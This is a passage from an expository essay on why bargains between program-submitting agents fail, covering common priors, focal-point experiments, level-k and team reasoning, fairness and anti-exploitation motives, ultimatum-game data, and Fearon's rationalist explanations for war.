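Bonanno quotes Stalnaker as saying that players in a simultaneous game choose independently, and turns this into a condition on beliefs. When a player imagines choosing differently, she must still consider the same opponent strategies possible. This may limit how a player's beliefs about her opponent can depend on her own choice. In a program game, the condition applies to the program that player 2 submits, but the slot that the program returns may still change.

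The condition would exclude many of the conditional beliefs in the previous section, where player 1's choice was evidence about player 2's program. Someone who accepts evidential reasoning would therefore reject the condition. It also doesn't prevent a clash, because the players in the original example had fixed beliefs and satisfied it.

We could instead rule out overconfidence by requiring players to give at least a small probability to every program they can't exclude. This eliminates some choices. If player 1 gives some probability to each of player 2's three programs, she can do better than her yielding and flexible programs by submitting a deferential one, which returns Slot 1 to the exact text "always Slot 1" and Slot 2 to everything else. The deferential program meets all three of player 2's programs, while her yielding and flexible programs each miss one.

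But player 2 also has a deferential program, with the slots reversed, and player 1's firm program gets 3 against it. So caution changes which program each player hopes to meet, but each still has a reason to be firm. If each thinks the other is likely to be cautious and deferential, both will be firm and they will clash again.

**Unexplained disagreement.** A common prior is a stronger limit. Aumann and Brandenburger define it to mean that the players' probabilities differ only because their information differs, as if they had started with the same probabilities. They mention Aumann's earlier result that if players share a prior and are rational whatever they learn, their choices form a correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over pairs of strategies in which no player wants to switch after learning her own strategy.

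This would limit how often the players clash. Suppose they only ever submit firm or flexible programs, though they could switch to any other. The following prior makes a clash between firm programs as likely as it can be:

| | Player 2 firm | Player 2 flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 firm** | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Player 1 flexible** | 1/4 | 0 |

When player 1 is about to submit her firm program, she thinks player 2 is flexible with probability 1/4 ÷ 3/4 = 1/3. This is the threshold at which being firm is as good as conceding. If the prior made the clash any more likely, at least one player's probability that the other is flexible would fall below the threshold, and that player would prefer to concede. Players with a common prior could therefore clash at most half the time in this case, whereas players without one could clash every time.

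It is harder to say why two bargainers should share a prior. Different developers might have built them, or they might have learned from different opponents. And if DiGiovanni is right that past dealings do little to settle what an agent should believe, two agents could reasonably hold different probabilities.

DiGiovanni and colleagues instead assume that opponents won't punish renegotiation without a reason. Their assumptions limit what player 1 can believe about how a program responds, but leave her free to be as confident as she likes that player 2 will concede, so the players' default demands can still clash. If the assumptions and the theorem's other conditions hold, though, each player in the Scheduling Game can secure a payoff of at least 1. This makes the assumptions more useful than common knowledge of rationality, which doesn't guarantee the players anything better than a missed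 meeting. They are also easier to challenge, since a critic only has to describe an opponent with a good reason to punish, as Finnveden did.

DiGiovanni suggests two other possible sources of limits. One is selection, since agents with certain beliefs and strategies may be more likely to survive, or developers may be more likely to keep using them. Selection could narrow the possibilities if agents bargained often, under conditions similar to the ones they would face later. The other is whatever makes a strategy stand out. That could help even in a single bargain, but as Bernheim points out, an option's prominence guides the players only if they all recognize it.

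## Explaining failed bargains by focal points

Schelling thought that bargainers often agree because one option stands out to both of them. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he called such an option a focal point. Each player expects the other to choose it, and expects the other to expect the same of her. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) discusses his example of two army commanders who must each decide where to stop advancing. A river may be the obvious place, even if they can't communicate. Stopping there may leave one army with less territory, but Schelling argued that its commander should still do so, because the other side expects him to.

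The feature that stands out can be trivial. In Schelling's words, "any key that is mutually recognised as the key becomes the key". On this account, bargainers fail to agree when nothing stands out, or when something different stands out to each of them.

Schelling expected focal points to matter even when the players can talk. With a deadline, the players make their last offers without time for a reply, so they end up playing a game without communication. If both know which agreement would stand out at that point, they can expect from the start to reach it.

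### Matching when interests agree and when they conflict

People are good at finding focal points when they don't care which option they match on. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, compared what people choose freely with what they choose when trying to match a partner. Someone picking any number may choose a favorite, while someone trying to match may choose 1 because it comes first. The two sets of answers differed in some tasks, as Schelling had predicted. So the option that stands out to a player can differ from the one she expects someone else to choose.

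*The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested what happens when the players also disagree about which match is better. Each player chose between options labeled X and Y, and they earned money only if they chose the same one. In the version with equal payoffs, each player got $5 for any match. In the others, one player got more from matching on X and the other got more from matching on Y. The last column shows how often two players drawn at random would match.

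| Payoffs from a match | Players choosing X | Expected rate of matching |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 and $5 | 52% | 38% |
| $6 and $5 | 48% | 46% |
| $10 and $5 | 48% | 47% |

With a difference of ten cents, players matched less than half the time, which is worse than they would have done by tossing coins. The players who would have gained from X chose it less often than those who would have lost by it. With larger differences, most players on both sides chose their own favorite, so the two sides again leaned toward different options.

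Higher stakes don't seem to solve the problem. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) ran similar games with payoffs from a tenth to three times the originals. Larger stakes made players more likely to match on the prominent label when payoffs were equal, but not when they were unequal.

### Dividing objects on a table

Labels work better when the game looks like a bargain. Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013), in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, showed two players a grid with a base for each of them and some discs worth money. Each player secretly claimed one or more discs. If both claimed the same disc, they both got nothing. Otherwise, each kept what they had claimed. In some games, one disc lay near each base, which suggested that each player should take the nearer one. In others, the positions gave no such hint. The table shows the players' expected earnings with two discs, as a share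 of the money available.

| Values of the two discs | One disc near each base | No such hint |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

The hint still helped when the discs were worth 6 and 5 or 8 and 3, but its effect nearly disappeared at 10 and 1. A later experiment separated conflict of interest from inequality by giving the same player more under either agreement, so the players had no reason to disagree about which to choose. They agreed more often than in games with a conflict, even when one player got 17 and the other 4, but less often than when payoffs were equal. Inequality therefore did some harm, but less than conflict did. Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng report in *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points* that making the label more prominent can offset some of this harm.

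When players had 90 seconds to see each other's claims and revise their own, location mattered less than Schelling had expected. They rarely left discs unclaimed, and they divided the discs as equally as they could. Location mainly influenced who got the larger share when several divisions were equally even and left the same number of discs unclaimed.

A player's role can also create a focal point. In a 1993 experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, two players could agree on an outcome worth 600 points to one and 200 to the other, or on the reverse. They reached player 1's favorite 19% of the time. This rose to 62% when player 1 chose first, even though player 2 did not learn her choice, and to 63% when player 1 could instead have taken an outside option worth 100 to each player, which was less than the 200 she would get from her worse agreement.

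This qualifies the earlier point that moving first gives a commitment no extra influence if the other player can't observe it. Player 1's unseen choice could not influence player 2, but both players knew that player 1 had moved first, and that knowledge may have led them to expect the same outcome.

### Cues that point in different directions

Bargains can also fail because there is more than one focal point. In a 1992 experiment by Mehta and colleagues, two players held four aces between them and could share £10 if their demands totalled no more than £10. An equal split was one focal point, but when one player held three aces and the other held one, splitting the money in proportion to the aces, £7.50 and £2.50, was another. Among players with one ace, 48% demanded £5 and 33% demanded £2.50. Among players with three, 52% demanded £5, 24% demanded £6 and 12% demanded £7.50. If we paired these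 players at random, at least 17% of pairs would fail to agree, because the player with one ace would demand £5 and the other would demand £6 or £7.50.

Even an equal division can be ambiguous. Alvin Roth and colleagues had players divide 100 lottery tickets, with a different cash prize for each player. If the prizes are $20 and $5, giving each player 50 tickets makes their chances equal, but their expected winnings are $10 and $2.50. Giving the first player 20 tickets and the second 80 makes their expected winnings $4 each. When the player with the smaller prize knew both prizes, agreements tended toward equal expected winnings. Otherwise, they tended toward an equal division of the tickets.

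### Level-k reasoning

Level-k reasoning is one formal explanation of these results. It starts with level-0 players, who don't think strategically. A level-1 player picks the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player picks the best reply to level 1, and so on.

Suppose level-0 players in the Scheduling Game pick a slot at random. If player 1 is level-1, her expected payoff is 1 from Slot 1 and 1/3 from each of the others, so she picks Slot 1. A level-1 player 2 picks Slot 2 by the same reasoning.

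| Level | Player 1 picks | Player 2 picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |
| 2 | Slot 2 | Slot 1 |
| 3 | Slot 1 | Slot 2 |

The pattern repeats at higher levels. Players meet only if one is at an odd level and the other at an even one, and nobody above level 0 picks Slot 3. If a fraction a of players are at odd levels and the rest are at even ones, a random pair meets with probability 2a(1 − a), which is at most one half.

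Crawford and colleagues favor an explanation of this kind for their results. In their version, level-0 players are drawn to higher payoffs and use labels to break ties. Players therefore follow the label and match when the payoffs are equal, but the label loses its influence when the payoffs differ.

The model can also explain why players gave way over ten cents but not over a dollar. Suppose a level-1 player thinks a level-0 opponent picks its own favorite 52% of the time. Giving way is worth 0.52 × $5 = $2.60. In the ten-cent game, holding out is worth 0.48 × $5.10, or about $2.45, so she gives way. Holding out is worth $2.88 if her favorite pays $6 and $4.80 if it pays $10, so she holds out in both cases.

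### Team reasoning

In team reasoning, a player asks what "we" should do instead of what "I" should do. She looks for the combination of choices that is best for the players as a group, then plays her part in it.

This theory easily explains why people match on X when the payoffs are equal. But X and Y remain equally good for the group when each favors a different player by the same amount, so players should still choose by the label. The strong effect of a ten-cent difference is therefore hard to explain with this theory.

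Team reasoning's recommendation in the Scheduling Game depends on whether the players can use the slot numbers. If they can, Slot 1 might stand out because it comes first, and its total payoff of 4 is better for the group than Slot 3's total of 2. If they can't, Slots 1 and 2 are symmetric, and the players have no basis for choosing between them. If each player tosses a coin to pick one of the two, they meet half the time and get 1 each on average, the same as from meeting in Slot 3. A team that dislikes risk or inequality would therefore choose Slot 3, while one that cares only about average payoffs would be indifferent.

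In *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) consider a similar game with a much more attractive third option. Matching on the three options is worth (10, 9), (9, 10) and (9, 9) to the two players. Guessing between the first two earns each player only 4.75 on average, so a team reasoner would clearly choose the third.

In their experiments on games with this structure, neither theory consistently predicted what players did. Players were more likely to choose the best option for the group if it gave more equal payoffs than the others. They were less likely to choose it if each of the other options, taken separately, was better for the players. Slot 3 has both features, because it is the only outcome with equal payoffs and either alternative would make one player better off and the other no worse off.

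Even small details of an experiment may change how people reason. In a 2010 study by Nicholas Bardsley and colleagues, players who chose the same option each earned 10 if it was one of four indistinguishable options, or 9 if it was the fifth. Guessing among the first four earns 2.5 on average, so a team does best by choosing the 9. Most players chose it in Amsterdam, but in Nottingham they chose all five options about equally often. The Amsterdam players had also seen matching tasks in which the answer was the odd one out, which may have led them to look for something unique.

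In *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games*, Isoni and Sugden (2025) find further support for team reasoning when players claim objects on a table. But they also find that players favored by the objects' locations sometimes don't use that advantage. Faillo and colleagues doubt that any single theory will explain all such games.

### From salience to beliefs

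If the two firm programs clash in the Scheduling Game, saying that the players missed the focal point could mean several things. Player 1 may have thought the earliest slot was the obvious choice, while player 2 thought it was Slot 2, where they had met last time. Or both may have thought Slot 1 stood out, but player 2 expected player 1 to be uncomfortable with the advantage and give it up. A public reminder that Slot 1 is the default might prevent the first clash but would not prevent the second.

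We can tell these explanations apart only by saying what each player expected the other to do, and why. That supplies the belief β that the response-based method needs. DiGiovanni lists reasoning about what makes a strategy focal as one way of applying the method. The two approaches conflict only if someone treats salience as a sufficient explanation without saying how it changed the players' beliefs.

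Spelling out the beliefs also shows that a focal point can be obvious and still fail. Suppose the players choose slots directly, and player 1 thinks player 2 will pick Slot 3 with probability s, Slot 1 with probability t, and Slot 2 otherwise. Her three slots are then worth:

- 3t for Slot 1
- 1 − s − t for Slot 2
- s for Slot 3.

If s is 0.6 and t is 0.1, Slot 3 is worth 0.6 and the others 0.3 each, so she picks Slot 3. If t is 0.25 instead, Slot 1 is worth 0.75 and she holds out for it. In both cases she believes that player 2 will probably pick Slot 3, but in the second she holds out because she thinks player 2 is more likely to concede.

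Level-k reasoning fits the method easily because each level includes a belief about the opponent. Team reasoning fits less well because a team reasoner doesn't choose an action for its expected payoff, even if she can justify it that way when she expects the other player to reason as a team. In the second case above, she might still pick Slot 3 because it is best for the group, though Slot 1 would give her a higher expected payoff. The response-based method would then describe her choice correctly only if it counted her goals for the group among her values.

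### What Slot 3 adds in a program game

In a program game, a player who decides that Slot 3 is the natural compromise must still choose which program to submit. Player 1 could submit "always Slot 3", or an accommodating program that returns Slot 2 if the other program's text is "always Slot 2" and Slot 3 otherwise. Player 2 has the same options, with Slot 1 in place of Slot 2.

| | Player 2 firm | Player 2 "always Slot 3" | Player 2 accommodating |
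|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 firm** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Player 1 "always Slot 3"** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Player 1 accommodating** | 1, 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The accommodating program does at least as well as "always Slot 3" against every program in the table, and better against a firm one. It gives player 1 a payoff of 1 whatever player 2 submits, while the firm program gives her 3 if player 2 is accommodating and 0 otherwise. She should therefore be firm if she thinks player 2 is accommodating with probability greater than 1/3. The threshold was the same in the original example, where she was deciding whether to concede.

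The focal point helps in one case, when both players are willing to concede. With constant programs, two conceding players each picked the other's favorite and failed to meet, but two accommodating programs meet in Slot 3. If both players are confident that the other will accommodate, however, both are firm and still get nothing. Knowing that Slot 3 stands out is therefore not enough to predict the result, because each player also has to predict how the other's program will respond to a program that is willing to settle for Slot 3.

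### Do programs have focal points of their own?

Some programs may stand out because they are short or easy to describe. McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz all arrived at the program that cooperates with its own copy, which suggests that the idea stands out to people who think about the Prisoner's Dilemma. But two people can write the same idea as different text, and programs that compare texts need an exact match. Programs that use simulation or proof can recognize a cooperative opponent whose text differs from their own, so it may be enough for their owners to find the same idea.

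In bargaining, the players would also have to agree on whose favorite outcome to aim for. For example, the relabeled DupocBot and CupodBot clashed because each returned its own player's favorite slot when it found no proof. If both players had told their programs to return the lower-numbered slot in that case, the programs would have met in Slot 1. Both players might think of this simple rule, but player 2 would prefer one that picks the higher number. The experiments suggest that labels are least reliable when the players disagree in this way.

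The evidence on focal points comes mostly from people, who may share a language and culture that the designers of software agents don't. Background can matter even among people. Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing (2014) gave American and Indian participants a choice between two unequal outcomes and an equal one that paid each player an amount in between. Participants most often chose the equal outcome when no label stood out. Indian participants were more likely than Americans to choose an unequal outcome when the experimenters made it prominent, while Americans responded more strongly when the equal outcome was prominent. Researchers have begun to study focal points among software agents too, as in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026).

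A focal point might be more useful as a fallback after a clash than as an opening demand. DiGiovanni and colleagues suggest that both players in the Scheduling Game might be willing to renegotiate to Slot 3 because it is fair to both. Their later argument for the payoff floor also leads to Slot 3, but it relies on each player expecting to lose nothing by accepting that slot, rather than on fairness or prominence.

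The two arguments sometimes support different predictions. When Alice and Bob divide 100 units, an equal split stands out, but the floor is zero for both, so the floor argument gives Bob no reason to expect Alice's program to fall back to 50 each. He might expect it because equal splits are prominent, but he would also have to consider whether her program would demand more once it detected that his would accept 50.

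## Explaining failed bargains by motives

People often explain a failed bargain by saying that Bob held out because he didn't want Alice to exploit him, or because he wanted to punish an unfair demand. In *Taboo “equilibrium”*, DiGiovanni calls such claims heuristics and argues that they don't explain Bob's choice unless we can say why he would reason this way. Like salience, a motive helps explain his choice only if it is connected to what he expects Alice's program to do.

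### From motives to beliefs

DiGiovanni gives four examples. Suppose again that Alice and Bob are dividing 100 units, that each gets 10 if their demands clash, and that Bob commits to demanding 50 without reading Alice's program. The table pairs each motive with a belief that would justify his choice.

| Motive | Belief that would justify it |
|---|---|
| Bob does not want Alice to exploit him | Alice's program probably demands more from programs that back down |
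| Bob wants to punish unfair demands | Alice will demand less if she can tell that he would punish a high demand |
| Bob wants to deter Alice from demanding more | Alice's program can tell that he committed without looking, and demands less if he did |
| Bob reasons as if he moves first | Alice's program will adapt to his, but will treat him worse if his adapts to hers |

Bob can have the motive without the belief, and the two then predict different choices. For example, he may dislike being exploited, but standing firm is better than backing down only if Alice is more likely to demand 70 just from programs that back down than to demand 70 from everyone. If Bob assigns these probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3, standing firm is worth 4 less to him than backing down, so he should back down even if he dislikes exploitation as much as ever.

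*Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, describes a game of Chicken with the same conflict. One driver faces an opponent who moves first. She gets 0 if she dares and the opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and the opponent dares, and −10 if both dare. A normal opponent predicts her policy perfectly and swerves if she will dare no matter what, but a "crazy" one always dares. If the opponent is crazy with probability p, her expected payoff is −10p if she always dares and −1 if she swerves when the opponent dares.

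She should therefore be willing to swerve if p is above 1/10. A normal opponent will predict this and dare, so she does best by accepting some exploitation. The conflict is sharper if she considers that her opponent might be crazy only after seeing him dare, since a normal opponent might dare just to make her consider it. Macé and colleagues still prefer the policy that is best given her beliefs to the one that nobody can exploit.

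Once Alice has locked in a demand for 70, Bob may still want to punish her even if he knows that refusing can no longer change her demand. Refusing would leave her 60 worse off and him 20 worse off. If he wanted to punish her only to get a better offer, he should accept the 30.

Deterrence fails in a similar way if Alice's program can't tell whether Bob has looked. Suppose Bob thinks the program is equally likely to demand 50 from everyone or 70 from everyone. Looking first is then worth 40 to him, and committing without looking is worth 30. An analyst who assumed that Bob was trying to deter Alice would wrongly expect him to commit without looking.

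### An offer that Bob ignores

Reasoning "as if he moves first" is harder to define. DiGiovanni mentions moving first in "logical time", where the order depends on which agent's decision takes account of the other's, regardless of who decides earlier. The phrase can lead an analyst to make an unsupported prediction.

In DiGiovanni's example, Alice commits to a safe Pareto improvement, which would replace a clash with something better for both if Bob's program meets certain conditions. Bob doesn't know about her commitment because he has avoided learning about any of her choices. If we say that he reasons as if he moves first, we might predict that he will commit to a program that ignores all such offers, because a program that took account of Alice's offer would be "moving second", which is risky.

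DiGiovanni invented this argument as an illustration and does not find it compelling. "Moving second" could describe a program that backs down after a clash or one that renegotiates. As the earlier examples showed, Alice gains by demanding more from the program that backs down but not from the one that renegotiates.

Bob might still expect to do worse by letting his program depend on information about Alice's, whatever that information is. DiGiovanni allows for this, but says it is unclear why Bob would expect it.

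An agent can have a sound reason to refuse a procedure that would make conflict less harmful. In a 2023 essay on game and decision theory, DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems, Friendly and Clippy, that could join such a procedure. Clippy declines because it doesn't mind conflict much, is confident that Friendly will back down without the procedure, and expects Friendly to demand more if conflict would do less harm.

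Clippy and a system that simply refused to move second would both turn down the procedure, but for different reasons. Clippy should be willing to join if Friendly can prove that its demand will stay the same, while the other system would still refuse.

### Fairness and revenge as payoffs

The response-based method doesn't require players to be selfish. If Bob dislikes unequal outcomes or enjoys revenge, we can include this in his payoffs and follow the same steps.

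Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published a well-known model of such preferences in 1999. A player who receives x when the other receives a larger amount y values the outcome at

x − α(y − x),

where α measures how much she minds being behind. (A second term, which doesn't matter here, applies when she is ahead.)

If Bob accepts 30 and Alice gets 70, the outcome is worth 30 − 40α to him, or 20 if α = 0.25. A clash is still worth 10 to him and an equal split 50, because Alice gets no more than he does in either case. Compared with accepting 30, standing firm now leaves him 10 worse off against a program that demands 70 from everyone, and 30 better off against one that demands 70 only from programs that back down. He should stand firm if the second program is more than a third as likely as the first. When he cared only about his own share, the second program had to be more likely than the first.

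If α is above 0.5, Bob would rather clash than accept 30, so he stands firm whatever he believes about Alice. His motive is then enough to explain his choice. But we need independent evidence that his α is that high, such as how he has responded to unequal offers elsewhere, because inferring it only from his standing firm would just redescribe his choice.

Much of the evidence for these preferences comes from the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects. If she rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but people often refuse low offers. *Ultimatum Game*, a wiki article about ideas of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives acceptance rates from one experimental paper for a split of $10. The last column multiplies each rate by what the proposer keeps.

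| Offer to the responder | Accepted | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 |

Rejection rates differ between groups. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which almost half of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%. The unit suggests that inequality aversion, reciprocity or social norms influenced the responders.

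Inequality aversion can't be the whole explanation. *Ultimatum Game*, citing a 2003 paper by Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, notes that responders accept $2 far more often when they know the proposer could not have offered more, even though the split is just as unequal. This result fits two explanations. Responders may care whether the proposer chose to be unfair, which we could also include in their payoffs. Or, as the article suggests, they may act as if the proposer had predicted how they would respond, in which case refusing $2 makes sense only if the proposer could have offered more.

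### Generous offers without generosity

A fair offer doesn't show that the proposer values fairness. With the acceptance rates in the table, even a selfish proposer earns the most by offering $5. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) reports that human proposers offer slightly more than 40% on average, and most often exactly half. They could offer this much because they like fairness, because they expect responders to reject lower offers, or both.

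We could separate the two by taking away the responder's power to refuse. A selfish proposer would then keep everything, while a fair-minded one would still share. A commenter on *A case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* considers this situation and suggests that fairness may belong in an agent's utility function. Fairness still seems to matter when Alice alone decides and Bob can't punish her.

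Araujo and Uhlig also had six language models act as proposers, with stakes from $10 to $10,000. On average, GPT-5 mini offered 7.5% of the money and the small model Llama 3.2 offered 67.9%. Araujo and Uhlig call offers above half "altruistic" and suggest that training models to be polite and helpful may have caused them. But in the abstract of another version of the paper, they conclude that these offers "actually reflect acceptance risk".

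A selfish proposer could make a generous offer if it expected responders to reject lower ones. Suppose it believes they accept $7 out of $10 90% of the time, but $5 only half the time. Offering $7 would then earn it an expected $2.70, compared with $2.50 for offering $5. This belief would be badly wrong about people, who almost always accept $5. If a model makes generous offers because it expects lower ones to be rejected, showing it the true acceptance rates should make its offers smaller. An altruistic model would have less reason to change. This would be worth testing because a model's stated reasons for an offer may not be what produced it.

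### In defense of heuristics

DiGiovanni would still keep some heuristics, since they may capture something that current models leave out, but we need a reason to think that a particular heuristic does. The phrase "bargaining power", for example, is useful shorthand, but it can lead us to think that every way of making conflict less harmful reduces a player's bargaining power. DiGiovanni offers safe Pareto improvements as a counterexample.

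Rejections that look spiteful may also be a sensible response to a mixed population. In an example from *Ultimatum Game*, responders accept $3 out of $10 with probability 0.7. A proposer earns $4.90 on average by offering them $3, slightly less than the $5 it gets from an equal split. If some responders are "doves" who accept $3 with probability 0.9, the proposer earns $6.30 on average by offering $3 to a dove. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove, a proposer who can't tell them apart does better by offering everyone $3. The other responders then have to reject $3 more often to make an equal split more attractive again.

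An analyst who didn't know about the doves might mistake this for a taste for revenge. But doves don't fully explain how people behave. Responders as a whole, including any doves, accept $3 only 45% of the time, although an acceptance rate of around 70% would be low enough to discourage the offer.

Real bargainers may also use heuristics because they haven't thought through the consequences. Calvillo and Burgeno (2015), in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, found that people who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures how readily they question an intuitive answer, were more likely to accept unfair offers, so some rejections may come from a quick rule. DiGiovanni accepts that if people and current AI systems find crude heuristics intuitive, future AI bargainers might too, but finds it hard to say how strong this evidence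 is. In any case, it is evidence about how agents will reason, not about their incentives.

If Alice does follow such a rule, Bob can use it to predict her program. Suppose he knows that she refuses anything less than half because she hates unfairness. He can then expect a clash if he demands 60. Even if following the rule is bad for her, her motive helps explain his choice because it gives him a reason to expect that clash.

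### Accepting unfair splits only sometimes

Some anti-exploitation policies are precise enough to test. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposes accepting an unfair bargain only if both sides do worse than they would under the fair one. In one example, player 1 thinks the fair payoffs are 12 each, and player 2 thinks they are 11 for player 1 and 13 for player 2. Both get 8 if they fail to agree.

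If player 1 accepts (11, 13), other players have a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favor themselves. Accepting (10, 11) doesn't give them this reason, because player 2 gets less than the 12 that player 1 considered fair. Both players still get more than 8.

Later versions work like the Fair Policy and accept unfair demands only with a certain probability. In the version that *Probabilistic Negotiation* adapts from Yudkowsky's fiction, two players divide 10 units. If the proposer demands 6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so the proposer expects just under 5 and would do better by asking for half. For a demand of 7, the probability is a little further below 5/7. In Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, a proposer earns $4.98 on average by demanding $6 out of $10, and $4.97 by demanding $7.

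A proposer who knows the policy should therefore ask for 5. Whether Bob should adopt it depends on how many of his rivals would respond this way. Suppose that they would all demand 6 if he always accepted. A share r of them would ask for 5 if he adopted the policy, and the rest would demand 6 regardless. He gets 5 from each of the first group, and an average of about 4 × 5/6 = 3.33 from each of the others, so the policy is worth about

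5r + 3.33(1 − r) = 3.33 + 1.67r.

Always accepting is worth 4, so the policy is better only if r is above 0.4. Rejecting every demand above 5 would be worth 5r, so it would be better than always accepting only if r were above 0.8. The next table shows the same calculation for higher demands.

| Rival's demand | Bob's payoff if he always accepts | Policy's payoff if the rival doesn't respond | Policy is better if r is above |
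|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 3.33 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.14 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.1 |

The greedier the rivals are, the fewer of them have to respond, because Bob loses less by turning down a bad offer and gains more when a rival switches to 5.

To estimate r, Bob has to ask whether his rivals will learn his policy before they choose their demands. His wish to avoid exploitation is not evidence about that. *Probabilistic Negotiation* gives a first-hand account of trying the idea at work, where the employee had some reason to expect this. Before the boss chose a performance rating, the employee told the boss the probability of staying under each one: 100% for the best, 90% for average, 70% for below average, and 50% for a performance improvement plan. The employee received an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die, and stayed.

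A commenter on the post imagines a rival who replies that it locked in its demand before it knew whom it would face. As DiGiovanni argued about the Fair Policy, rivals may also deliberately avoid responding to Bob's policy, just as Bob avoids responding to theirs. If all of them do, r is 0 and the policy lowers Bob's payoff by about 0.67 whenever someone demands 6.

The policy also wastes some possible gains when the players honestly disagree about what is fair. If a rival thinks 6 is fair and Bob thinks 5 is, about one in six of their bargains fails. Stuart Armstrong's alternative, discussed in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2013 post, gives each player what the other considers her fair share. In the earlier example, the players get 11 and 12, which both prefer to 10 and 11.

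But under Armstrong's rule, a player's idea of fairness affects only the other player's payoff. As another commenter points out, she could threaten to change her idea of fairness without losing anything herself. Yudkowsky's version discourages this by making her lose something too.

### War without hostile motives

DiGiovanni recommends Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) as an example of explaining conflict by expected consequences. Fearon argues that under very broad conditions, there are settlements that two rational states would both prefer to a costly and risky war. An explanation of war therefore has to show what keeps leaders from reaching such a settlement. According to Fearon, rational leaders can fail to reach one only because states have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or because they cannot commit to a bargain.

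As an example of the first, suppose countries A and B both claim territory worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each of them. If A is weak, it has a 50% chance of winning, so it expects 40 from a war and will accept any settlement that gives it at least 40. If A is strong, its chance is 80%, and it will accept no less than 70. A knows whether it is weak or strong, but B knows only that A is weak with probability w.

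| B's offer to A | B's payoff if A is weak | B's payoff if A is strong | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 (A accepts) | 10 (A fights) | 10 + 50w |
| 70 | 30 (A accepts) | 30 (A accepts) | 30 |

B does better with the lower offer if w is above 0.4. When w is 0.5, B offers 40 and war breaks out half the time. A strong A can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak A would make the same announcement to get 70 instead of 40.

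In this example, B makes a low offer because it thinks A will probably accept, not because it has anything against A. Similarly, player 1 in the Scheduling Game holds out for Slot 1 because she thinks player 2 is probably flexible. An important difference is that player 2 may well have chosen a program by predicting player 1's program, whereas A didn't choose its strength by predicting B's offer.

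The second mechanism can cause a war even if neither side has secrets. Suppose both countries know that A's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 80% next year, and that a war now would settle the dispute for good. A could promise to keep dividing the territory equally. But next year B would expect only 10 from a war, so A could demand 90 and B would give in. If B cares mostly about the long run and can't hold A to its promise, it will prefer to fight now for an expected 40.

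Hatred could also cause a war, but only if it outweighed the costs. A war over the territory destroys 20 units in total. If fighting B gave A more than 20 units of satisfaction, no division of the territory would leave both countries better off than a war.
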